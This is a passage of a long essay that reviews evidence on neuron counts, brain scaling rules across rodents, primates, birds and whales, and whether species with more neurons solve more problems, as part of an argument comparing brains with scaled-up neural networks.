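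The evidence for this lag is moderate. Time since the split accounts for only about 20% of the variation across all the pairs. Dunbar gets a much closer fit by sorting the pairs into five clusters and fitting a line to each. But Dunbar sorted them by their distance from a fitted line, so the points in each cluster were bound to lie fairly close to a line. Venditti and colleagues attribute apparent lags to fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. Dunbar's analysis also uses straight lines, so it doesn't rule this out.

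Researchers also disagree about when hominins left the primate pattern. Dunbar finds that the australopithecines, the earlier, mostly small-brained hominins, still fitted it and that *Homo* left it about 2.5 million years ago. The study of genus *Homo* dates the change to about 3 million years ago. Miller and colleagues find that even the australopithecines in their data had brains more than 50% larger than expected. Each team compares the fossils with a different baseline.

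### Counting neurons

Brain mass would be a good enough measure of neuron number if a gram of brain contained the same number of neurons in every species. For a long time nobody could check this. Textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. When Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where these figures came from, none could name a source. The standard method was to count cells in thin slices under a microscope and multiply their density by the volume of the region. Neurons are much more crowded in some places than in others, so a few unrepresentative slices could make the total inaccurate.

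In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Lent published a method that avoids the problem by destroying the brain's structure. It works as follows.

1. The researchers harden the brain with a fixative, which protects the cell nuclei, and cut it into large parts such as the cortex and the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain.
2. They grind each part in a detergent solution. The detergent dissolves the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the nuclei whole. Since a brain cell has one nucleus, the number of nuclei equals the number of cells.
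3. They make the liquid up to a known volume, stain the DNA with a fluorescent dye, and shake the mixture until the nuclei are spread evenly.
4. They count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and multiply up to the full volume.
5. They treat another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein present in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. The share of nuclei that the antibody marks gives the share of cells that are neurons.

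If a sample of one millionth of the liquid contains 400 nuclei, the whole part had 400 million cells. If the antibody marks half of the nuclei, 200 million of those cells were neurons.

The method is quick and doesn't require neurons to be evenly spaced in the brain, but it loses all information about each neuron's location, size and connections. This is a serious problem for comparing brains with artificial neural networks, because parameters are usually compared to synapses, and two brains with the same number of neurons can have different numbers of synapses.

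In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group reported that the brains of four men averaged 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. About 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cortex, and fewer than 1 billion everywhere else. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in several other primates and rodents. A large cortex therefore need not contain an unusual proportion of the brain's neurons.

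### The rodent rule and the primate rule

Herculano-Houzel's group counted neurons in other mammals and found that brain mass grows with neuron number at different rates in different orders. Mass is proportional to N^1.55 in rodents and N^1.06 in primates, where N is the number of neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times as heavy, compared with about 11 times for a primate brain. This seems to be because the average neuron, including its branches, is larger in rodent species with more neurons but stays about the same size across primates.

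The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 g but has 3.7 billion neurons, and its cortex has about four times as many neurons as the capybara's.

If the capybara's brain grew to the human mass of 1,500 g, it would be 20 times as heavy. Under the rodent rule, neuron number is proportional to mass^(1/1.55), so the capybara would have 20^0.645, or 6.9, times as many neurons, about 11 billion. The capuchin's brain would be 29 times as heavy at the human mass, and under the primate rule it would have about 24 times as many neurons, or some 89 billion. Herculano-Houzel got similar results using the lines fitted to all the species instead of scaling up from a single animal.

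| | Rodent-type brain | Primate-type brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,500 g | 1,500 g | 1,508 g |
| All neurons | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kg, nearly four times the mass of the heaviest known animal brain. Using brain mass to compare neuron numbers across orders can therefore be wrong by a factor of seven or more.

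These calculations extend the rules far beyond the animals they were derived from, since no living rodent has a brain close to 1,500 g. They also don't correct for shared ancestry among species. Herculano-Houzel argues that the rules are meant to estimate neuron number from brain mass, whatever path evolution took, and that a second set of five primate species followed the same rule as the first. This argument is reasonable for rough estimates, but the lack of correction makes the exact exponents less certain.

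Neurons also may not be the right unit for comparing brains. If large rodents have larger neurons with more branches, each neuron may have more synapses and do more computation. Counting neurons would then exaggerate the primates' advantage.

### Apes, elephants, whales and birds

The primate rule predicts about 26 billion neurons for a chimpanzee's brain, which weighs a little under 400 g. In 2016, Collins and colleagues counted 3.7 billion neurons in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's cortex, which suggests about 7.4 billion in the whole cortex, a little under half the human number.

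In 2009, Herculano-Houzel used the rodent and primate scaling rules to predict how many neurons a 4.2 kg elephant brain would have. The rodent rule gave 23 billion, with 3 billion in the cortex, and the primate rule gave 241 billion, with 62 billion in the cortex. In 2014, her group counted the neurons of one African elephant and found 257 billion, but only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Nearly all the rest were in the cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a trunk requires many neurons there. The total is close to the primate prediction only by coincidence, because the cortex is near the rodent prediction and the cerebellum fits neither.

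| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 26 billion (predicted) | 7.4 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3–4 kg | – | 37 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
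| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The idea that only cortical neurons matter could explain the elephant, but it doesn't explain the pilot whale. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the pilot whale's cortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure in the table. However, they sampled slices under a microscope, a method that also gives higher numbers for humans, between 21 and 26 billion. By this method, the pilot whale has perhaps one and a half times as many cortical neurons as a person. An earlier estimate for the minke whale, also from slices, was about 13 billion, fewer than in humans.

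The false killer whale is a close relative of the pilot whale and has a brain of similar size. Herculano-Houzel's rules predict that it has 3 billion cortical neurons if whales scale like rodents and 55 billion if they scale like primates. She considered the rodent rule more likely because the few available measurements showed that whale neurons are thinly spread. However, the pilot whale estimate is much closer to the primate prediction. Until someone counts a large whale's cortical neurons with the dissolving method, we can't be sure that humans have the most of any animal.

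Birds have more neurons than the mammal rules predict for their brain mass. Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that songbirds and parrots have, on average, about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows, ravens and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, which is arranged in clusters instead of a layered sheet. As a result, a raven has about as many neurons in its pallium as a capuchin monkey has in its cortex, though the raven's brain is roughly a quarter as heavy.

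Songbird neurons are less densely packed in larger brains. A goldcrest, one of the smallest songbirds, has about 164 million neurons in a brain that weighs a third of a gram. A raven's brain is about 40 times as heavy but has only 13 times as many neurons. In this respect songbirds resemble rodents more than primates, but their neurons are so densely packed to begin with that even the largest songbirds have more neurons per gram of brain than monkeys do.

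The bird figures help the scaling argument because, if neurons are what matter, they could explain why an animal with a small brain might be clever. But they also complicate it, because several ways of packing neurons into a brain have evolved, so a rule that holds for one lineage is a poor guide to another.

### Is the human brain an ordinary primate brain?

The third premise of the scaling argument is based on Herculano-Houzel's description of the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". This description combines two claims. The first is that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. The evidence for this is good, since the human brain has 86 billion neurons and the predicted number is 93 billion.

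Herculano-Houzel also concludes that humans have ordinary brains for their bodies and that great apes have oversized bodies. In her group's sample of smaller primates, such as monkeys and galagos, the brain makes up about 2% of body mass, as it does in humans. The human brain was only 10% heavier than the brain-to-body trend in that sample predicts. Gorillas and orangutans can weigh as much as people or more, but their brains are about a third as heavy. If a gorilla's 500 g brain were 2% of its body mass, the gorilla would weigh 25 kg.

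Miller and colleagues reject the 10% figure. They object that the analysis did not correct for how closely species are related, and that it included humans when fitting the line they were compared with, which pulls the line towards humans and makes them look less unusual. Their own model used 225 living primate species and ten extinct hominins, corrected for relatedness, and left out all hominins when making its predictions. It predicted a brain volume of 438 ml for a primate with a human's body mass and place in the family tree. The average for fossil *Homo sapiens* is 1,478 ml, which is 238% larger.

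Much of the gap between 10% and 238% comes from how each side treats the apes. Herculano-Houzel fits a line without them and then judges them to be exceptions. Miller and colleagues' model gives close relatives more weight than distant ones, so apes strongly influence its prediction for humans. If ape bodies really are oversized, that would lower the predicted brain mass for humans and make human brains look larger by comparison. Miller and colleagues found that gorillas have small brains for their bodies, and suggest that increased body mass may be the reason. The low ape slope found by Smaers and colleagues, which they trace mainly to variation in body size, also fits Herculano-Houzel's account.

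Gorillas may well have unusually large bodies, but that can't be the whole explanation, because humans also have unusually large brains. Between *Australopithecus africanus* and fossil *Homo sapiens*, average female body mass nearly doubled, from 30 to 57 kg, while brain volume more than tripled, from 464 to 1,478 ml. Since *Homo erectus*, brain volume has increased with no change in female body mass.

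This dispute matters less to the scaling argument than it appears to. The argument depends on human brains being large and otherwise much like those of other primates, not on their being the right size for human bodies. The two sides mostly agree on the makeup of the brain. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex, the main part of the cortex, is about as large as expected given the rest of the brain. When they ignored body mass, humans were not a statistical outlier in brain size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later paper from Herculano-Houzel's side, found that the human ratio of cortical neurons to those elsewhere in the brain is also as expected for a primate, and that some other primates have a higher ratio.

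These comparisons concern large parts of the brain, so they would miss small changes in connections or in the relative size of regions within the cortex. Herculano-Houzel expects that such changes contribute to human cognition alongside the number of neurons. The counts therefore support the claim that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, but not the claim that size is the only important difference.

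## Whether species with more neurons solve more problems

An animal's neuron count does not show what the animal can do, so researchers have to give many species comparable problems and see whether those with larger brains, or more neurons, do better. Most of this work is on primates, because nearly all of them rely on eyesight and have capable hands, so they can take the same tests.

### Ranking the primates

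Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, gathered decades of laboratory experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species), from mouse lemurs to great apes. There were nine kinds of experiment. In one, an animal had to see which of several crossing strings led to food. In another, it learned which of two objects hid a reward, then had to switch when the experimenter swapped them. A third kind tested memory. In a 1932 experiment of this kind, animals watched someone put food in one container of each of eight pairs. After a delay, chimpanzees chose correctly 87% of the time and macaques 61%.

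The team combined results only when the procedures were nearly identical, which left 30 separate rankings, many covering just two or three genera. They fitted a model in which a genus's rank on a test depended on its general ability, any special talent for that kind of test, and chance. They found no significant special talents. General ability alone put 194 of 229 pairs of genera (85%) in the right order. Great apes ranked clearly above every other group.

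The 85% measures how well the ability scores fit the same rankings the team used to calculate them. The scores would probably do less well on new experiments. The team also left out procedures that showed no differences between genera. Special talents would have been hard to detect in any case, because most genera had taken only a few of the tests.

In 2007 members of the same group compared the scores with eight measures of brain size. Whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted ability well, while measures that corrected for body size did not, according to *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Grand Valley State University's announcement of the results. These findings favour total brain size over the encephalization quotient. But Deaner thought that elephants and whales, among other cases, made some correction for body size necessary, and he said the group had too few species to settle the question.

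In a study published in 2022, ManyPrimates, an international collaboration of laboratories and zoos, avoided the difficulty of combining old experiments by giving a single memory test to 421 animals from 41 species. Apes remembered best, followed by monkeys from Africa and Asia. Monkeys from the Americas, and lemurs and their relatives, scored lower. Closely related species had similar scores, but they also tend to have similar diets and social lives, so the team could not separate the effects of diet and social life from those of shared ancestry. The effect of brain size is hard to separate from ancestry for the same reason.

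### A general factor across species

Laboratory tests cover few species, so *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) used reports of behaviour instead. The researchers searched more than 4,000 articles for cases in which primates solved a problem in a new way, learned from others, used tools or extracted hidden food, and added published counts of deception. Scientists write more about some species than others, so the team adjusted the counts for the amount of research on each.

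Across 62 species, the five counts were positively correlated. A single factor accounted for 65% of their variation, or 53% after a correction for shared ancestry. It resembles the g factor in human test scores, but describes differences between species rather than between people. Great apes, capuchins, baboons and macaques scored highest. Because these groups are scattered across the family tree, the team concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times.

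The factor was related to most measures of brain size. The table gives r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another.

| Brain measure | r² across species | r² after correcting for shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex volume (logarithm) | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Neocortex and striatum divided by brainstem | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Neocortex divided by the rest of the brain | 0.35 | 0.27 |
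| Neocortex compared with the size expected from the rest of the brain | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Much of the raw relationship arises because closely related species share both large brains and high scores. After correcting for shared ancestry, brain size explains at most 27% of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement error, because counts of published anecdotes are a rough measure of intelligence.

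Fernandes, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues tested whether intelligence and brain size had evolved in the same way in *Macroevolutionary patterns and selection modes for general intelligence* (2020). They found that general intelligence had changed up to ten times as fast as most measures of brain volume, and that total brain size was among the measures it resembled least. If so, something besides volume must have produced many of the differences between primates. But measurement error could account for part of the result. Intelligence scores contain far more error than brain volumes, and if two closely related species get different scores by chance, their intelligence will appear to have evolved quickly.

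It is also unclear what the general factor represents. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, warn that a statistical factor need not be general intelligence in the sense of reasoning and flexible behaviour. Researchers have increasingly tested whether it is in rodents, but have hardly begun to in primates and birds. Burkart and colleagues also describe a theory that separate abilities strengthen one another as an animal develops. Larger brains take longer to mature, so these effects would have more time to build up. Species with large brains would then do well at everything even if no single resource, such as a stock of neurons, produced all their abilities.

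### Self-control in 36 species

In the largest experiment of this kind, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (*The Evolution of Self-Control*, 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. The species included primates, birds, rodents, carnivores and an elephant species.

In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, so the animal can see the food directly in front of it. The animal fails if it bumps into the wall instead of going round to the end. Each animal has ten attempts. In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food in container A three times. The experimenter then puts food in A again but moves it to container B while the animal watches. The animal fails if it doesn't search B first.

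Brain volume accounted for 43% of the variation between species in the cylinder score and 60% in the average of both tasks. Brain volume relative to body mass accounted for only 3% of the variation in the average. Among primates, the range of foods a species eats mattered more than brain volume, and the two together accounted for 80% of the variation. An animal with a varied diet may need more self-control, or may more easily get enough energy to support a large brain.

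*The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* used the same data and found that species whose young depend on their parents for longer also do better on the cylinder task. This fits Cannell's formula, which includes learning time. But if brain size, diet and length of childhood vary together, a correlation between scores and any one of them is weak evidence that it is the cause.

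The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the study and the lowest score on the A-not-B task. Larger-brained species did significantly better on this task when the elephant was excluded, but the relationship was much weaker when it was included. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* (Nautilus), Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants may have too few neurons in the prefrontal part of the cortex for such decisions. But an African elephant has about five times as many cortical neurons as a capuchin monkey. A shortage of neurons is therefore unlikely to explain why the Asian elephant came last, unless remarkably few of an elephant's cortical neurons are prefrontal or the Asian species is very different from the African.

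A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, argues that only monkeys and apes can suppress a habitual response. On the A-not-B task, they were the only group to beat chance and the only one in which larger-brained species did better. But the evidence for the other groups is thin, because the comparison with chance included six species of lemurs and their relatives and only three birds, and each animal made a single attempt. On the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues found that larger-brained species did better among the other animals too.

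Critics also doubt that either task measures self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects that neither task lets the animal choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. The tasks test whether an animal can hold back an unhelpful movement, which is a more basic skill.

### Ravens, parrots and pallial neurons

Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to the crow genus, *Corvus*. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table shows their scores beside some from the earlier experiment.

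| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on the cylinder task |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95.0% |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95.0% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |

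Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, although a jackdaw's brain is about one ninety-fourth the size of a gorilla's. Brain volume therefore cannot predict scores across birds and mammals together, although among the birds, species with larger brains did better. The task was also too easy to separate the best animals. Ravens and chimpanzees both got everything right, and a harder version might have shown a large difference between them.

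Since birds pack their neurons tightly, neuron number might predict scores better than brain volume does. Herculano-Houzel (2017), in *Numbers of neurons as biological correlates of cognitive capability*, argued that cognitive capability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex or, in birds, the pallium. Ravens and capuchins fit this well, since both have a little over a billion such neurons and their scores are nearly equal. Jackdaws fit less well, because they have only about half a billion. Rhesus macaques have more cortical neurons than capuchins, about 1.7 billion, but scored 16 percentage points lower.

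Parrots are the most difficult case for the neuron account. They have many pallial neurons and are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward. But the four species in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor* did much worse than crows on the cylinder task, and improved markedly with practice. Either parrots are bad at stopping themselves despite their neurons, or the task also measures something else. By contrast, the great tits in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, whose brains weigh about a gram, were right about 80% of the time, as often as rhesus macaques.

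Experience with transparent objects may explain part of this. An animal that has never encountered clear plastic has no reason to expect a barrier in front of the food. All the crows, ravens and jackdaws had seen transparent surfaces before the test. Kabadayi and colleagues also found that four of the seven bird species in the earlier experiment improved over their ten attempts. Some of the differences between species may therefore come from the objects their keepers had given them.

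### Carnivores and a puzzle box

In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues reported a test that depended less on seeing through plastic. They put food in latched metal boxes, in sizes to suit different animals, and gave them to 140 zoo animals from 39 species of carnivore. About a third of the animals opened a box. Bears succeeded about 70% of the time, while meerkats and mongooses never did. Species with large brains for their body mass did better, so relative brain size predicted success here, though it had not in the primate rankings.

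Neuron number does not easily explain the bears' success. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles* reports that the brown bear's cortex is about ten times as large as a cat's but has roughly the same number of neurons, some 250 million. Bears may owe their success to strength or persistence. Neuron number may not explain why raccoons are so good at solving problems either. Their cat-sized brains have about as many cortical neurons as dogs' brains, but Benson-Amram points out that raccoons also have very skilful paws, and that many of the extra neurons could process touch.

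Showing that species with more neurons solve more problems requires behavioural tests as well as neuron counts. When Herculano-Houzel's group found about 430 million cortical neurons in dogs and 250 million in cats, she told Scientific American that dogs "have what it takes to have more cognitive capability than cats", but the counts can't confirm this prediction about behaviour. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (2022) similarly attributes the intelligence of crows to large numbers of neurons in the parts of the pallium that combine information. What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023) goes further and uses neuron number as a stand-in for intelligence when considering how much moral concern animals deserve. Estimates of intelligence based on neuron counts can't be used as evidence that neurons produce intelligence.

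### A survey of judged intelligence

In *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), the research group AI Impacts tried to compare birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons. It paired squirrel monkeys with blue-and-yellow macaws, which both have a little over 3 billion neurons in the whole brain, and owl monkeys with African grey parrots, which both have about 1.5 billion. If the mammalian cortex works better than the bird pallium, the monkeys should seem more intelligent than the parrots. If neuron number matters more, the squirrel monkey and macaw should seem more intelligent than the owl monkey and grey parrot.

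The researchers collected reports of how each kind of animal behaves in the wild and wrote summaries that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Then 83 people, nearly all recruited online, rated the "cognitive complexity" of the behaviour on a ten-point scale and judged which types of behaviour were the best evidence of intelligence.

Overall, participants rated the two animals with more neurons, squirrel monkeys and macaws, higher than owl monkeys and grey parrots, and they did not consistently favour birds or monkeys. Nearly all the difference came from tool use, which participants considered the best evidence. Squirrel monkeys and macaws each scored over 3.5 points more for tool use than the other two animals. Results for other behaviour were mixed. Owl monkeys scored 1.5 points higher than macaws for navigation and choice of shelter, and grey parrots scored 0.9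 points higher than owl monkeys for social behaviour.

AI Impacts acknowledges several weaknesses in the survey. Nobody tested the method on animals whose order was already known. The participants were not experts and read short summaries with little context. Scientists had studied some of the animals much more than others, and much of the information on grey parrots came from two works by one author. The survey also assumed that animals with no reported tool use did not use tools, even though captive grey parrots do. This last weakness is serious because tool use decided the overall result.

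Two further points weaken the comparison. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African greys were better than macaws at waiting for a preferred food, the reverse of their order in the survey. The pairs were also matched on neurons in the whole brain, but parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than monkeys do. If pallial neurons are what matter, each parrot should have beaten the monkey it was paired with. Tegan McCaslin, who ran the survey, concludes mainly in *Primates vs birds* (2019) that primates are not in a class of their own, and suggests that evolution often increased intelligence by adding neurons instead of refining the design.

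### What small nervous systems can do

Insects and spiders can solve some difficult problems with very few neurons. A honeybee has about a million, while a raven has about two billion. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to choose whichever pattern matched one they had just seen. The bees could then apply the rule to new patterns, and bees trained on smells could apply it to colours. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues showed that bumblebees could learn, by watching another bee, to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. The trained bee had always moved the ball farthest from the target, but the observers often chose a nearer one, so they had not just copied what they saw.

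*Portia*, the jumping spider that Branwen mentions, can plan a route. In experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson published in 1997, a spider on a raised platform could see prey, but only one of two walkways led to it. To get to either walkway, the spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. The spiders usually chose the correct walkway, even when they had to move away from the prey first or pass the wrong entrance.

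If an animal with so few neurons can solve a problem, solving it doesn't require a large brain. A larger brain could still help an animal solve more kinds of problem, learn with less training or act faster. Reader and colleagues suggest that in primates, a larger brain makes flexible behaviour more varied, not merely possible. Comparing how many different problems each species can solve would therefore be more informative than comparing whether each can solve a particular one, but nobody has given bees or spiders anything like the range of tests that monkeys have taken.

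### Fair tests and agreement between them

Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, identifies two long-standing problems in this research: how to measure brain size, and how to measure and compare abilities across species. An animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

- Its body may not suit the apparatus. A tube that a monkey reaches into with a hand is a different problem for a bird that has to put its head inside.
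- It may rely on other senses. Almost all the primate tests use vision, and lemurs have poorer eyesight than monkeys but a better sense of smell.
- It may not care about the reward, or may be afraid of the equipment. In 2025 the ManyBirds project reported how more than 1,400 birds from 136 species reacted to a strange object beside their food, and some species hesitated far longer than others.
- It may lack relevant experience, or have more than its rivals. In one set of experiments, black lemurs seemed to learn as well as most monkeys and apes, but they had generally had five to fifteen times as many trials on each problem.

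Small details of an experiment's design can reverse how species rank. In one experiment that Deaner and colleagues included, macaques beat all three kinds of great ape tested. The objects were in clear plastic bins, which later work found very distracting for some species.

In *Beyond Brain Size*, Logan, Avin and colleagues respond by focusing on specialised abilities and the parts of the nervous system behind them. But there is still a good argument for general comparisons. A single test may favour some animals, but if many different tests rank species in much the same order, no single bias is likely to explain the ranking.

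Among primates, the tests largely agree. The laboratory rankings correlate with Reader and colleagues' counts of behaviour in 18 genera (r² = 0.36, or 0.23 after correction for ancestry). MacLean and colleagues' self-control scores also correlate with those counts. Apes came first in the ManyPrimates memory test, as they had in the laboratory rankings. The counts are mostly of spontaneous behaviour, so awkward equipment can't explain why they agree with the experiments.

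The agreement is weaker in detail. Much of it comes from great apes scoring above all the other groups. Reader and colleagues found no significant difference in average score among three of those other groups (lemurs and their relatives, American monkeys, and African and Asian monkeys). The laboratory tests are also alike in that all reward the animal with food and most require it to use its hands. Deaner and colleagues answer that in many of these tests every animal first mastered the necessary movements, and differences appeared only when the problem became harder.

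Outside primates, researchers have fewer tests to compare, and two measures of restraint can disagree badly, as the parrots' results show. Some of the best evidence comes from survival rather than tests. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which larger-brained birds and mammals were more likely to survive when people released them in new places. However, most of these comparisons use brain size relative to body size, whereas total brain size better predicts primates' test results. The review also notes that animals with large brains tend to have richer senses and finer control of movement, which could help them survive even if they reason no better.

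### Is there a power law for intelligence?

Biologists have measured power laws between brain mass and body mass, and between brain mass and number of neurons. Some writers refer to a power law between brain size and intelligence as though it had been measured too, but none of the cross-species studies described here fitted a power law for intelligence. Most of their data could not support one, because a ranking of species does not determine an exponent.

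Ranking species by their test results doesn't determine how intelligence scales with brain mass. Suppose three species have brains of 1, 10 and 100 g, and every test ranks them in that order. If we give them intelligence scores of 1, 2 and 4, the scores follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If we give them scores of 1, 10 and 100, the exponent is 1. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 don't follow a power law, because each tenfold increase in brain mass adds the same amount. All three sets of scores match the test ranking. If scores follow a power law with exponent b, raising every score to a positive power k changes the exponent to kb without changing the order.

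Deaner and colleagues derived their ability scores from rankings by assuming that ability follows a bell curve, so the distances between genera depend partly on that assumption. AI Impacts also had to guess how intelligence relates to neuron number when it judged whether a twofold difference in neurons was large enough to study. It supposed that intelligence rises with the logarithm of neuron number, which is not a power law.

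A correlation also doesn't give the exponent, because an r² of 0.6 measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

The share of errors an animal makes resembles a network's loss, but on the cylinder task it doesn't follow a consistent power law in brain size. Rhesus macaques made errors 20% of the time, and bonobos, whose brains are almost four times as large, made errors 5% of the time. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about −1. From capuchins to gorillas the error rate went up, which gives an exponent of about +0.2. Chimpanzees and ravens made no errors, and a power law never reaches zero. Kabadayi and colleagues came closer to measuring a general relationship when they modelled how the chance of success changed with the logarithm of brain volume in ten bird species. Their result still applies only to the tube they used, and a longer or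 less familiar one would have given different numbers.

Researchers could measure an exponent for something with natural units, such as how many hiding places an animal can remember or how many trials it needs to learn a rule. They would probably get a different exponent for each ability, as machine-learning teams do when they change the data or the way they count parameters. But those teams can compare all their models by their loss on the same text. To compare animals, someone would first have to decide how much weight to give better memory for hiding places relative to faster learning, which no experiment can settle.

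## What separates humans from other apes

Most rankings of primate intelligence leave out humans, the species that the scaling argument is mainly about. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and about three times as many neurons. Humans have language, mathematics and cities, while chimpanzee technology consists of about twenty kinds of tool. For the sufficiency claim to hold, the difference in brain size, together with training, must explain this difference in achievements.

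The capacity account, that humans can store and process more information of every kind than other apes, comes closest to this claim. According to domain-specific accounts, humans differ because of one or more particular adaptations, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds. According to cultural accounts, people are clever mostly because they learn from one another, so useful knowledge builds up over generations.

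### The capacity account

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that a genetic increase in information capacity is enough to explain language, logic, complex tools and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others know and want). They define capacity as the amount of information that a mind can store, and pass between its parts, in a given time. They make no claim about differences within a species, which they think may have other causes.

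They object to domain-specific theories because each one treats a different ability as the key to human uniqueness, and because an adaptation for grammar would do little for mathematics or toolmaking. Their own theory makes three predictions.

If humans differ from other animals only in degree, other animals should have some success at tasks that researchers once thought only humans could do, and several species do. After seeing two identical shapes, crows and chimpanzees can learn to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. With extra training, macaques can learn to arrange symbols in a nested order, as people do spontaneously. But these results are evidence only against theories in which a human ability appeared from nothing. They don't rule out a specialised adaptation for language, because it would also have evolved from something simpler, which other primates might share.

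The theory also predicts that humans will do better on basic tests of learning and memory, even when the material is meaningless. Cantlon and Piantadosi collected many such comparisons.

| Test | Humans | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to pick the odd object out of three 90% of the time | about 200 (ages 3 to 5), 96 (age 6) | 2,208 (chimpanzees), 3,508 (monkeys) |
| Trials needed to tell sequences apart 90% of the time | 30 | 400 (macaques) |
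| Longest sequence of locations repeated better than chance | 6 | 4 (baboons) |
| Accuracy at recalling the places of six briefly shown numerals | 80% | 65% (trained chimpanzees) |

An adaptation for grammar or inferring what others think would not obviously help with any of these tests, but language and upbringing might. A four-year-old has words for "same" and "different" and has played many games whose rules adults explained. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction speeds up children's learning, but they think children also have an inborn advantage.

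Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, are less sure. They reviewed much of the same research and found little evidence so far that humans are vastly better at general-purpose thinking. In one well-known experiment, a young chimpanzee beat university students at a test of remembering locations. When other students practised as much as the chimpanzee had, they easily outperformed it. Laland and Seed still consider a large general advantage possible, given how much human and chimpanzee brains differ.

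### From degree to kind

The third prediction is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Suppose an animal sees the letters A, B, A, B one at a time. It can't see that the pair repeats until the fourth letter. An animal that can hold only three items in memory never has the whole pattern in mind, so it can only memorise fragments, while one that can hold four can form the rule "repeat the pair" and apply it to C, D, C, D.

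Cantlon and Piantadosi tested the idea more generally with a model that searches for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. If that program is shorter than the sequence, the sequence contains a pattern that a learner could use. Sequences of up to four or five items generally had no shorter program, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Usable patterns began to appear in longer sequences.

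Computer scientists have proved something similar about machines whose working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of their input. These machines can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. They cannot check, for example, that a long row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. Human grammar seems to require patterns outside this class.

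These arguments show that a difference of degree can become a difference of kind, but not that apes and humans fall on opposite sides of such a threshold. The baboons in the table could repeat four locations, and the trained chimpanzees performed within the human range with five numerals. If holding four items were enough, both species should be able to find the rule in ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that comparing four items is harder than storing them, since children can remember four things long before they can reason about a relation between four things. But that answer makes the threshold harder to locate, and chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can compare one relation with another.

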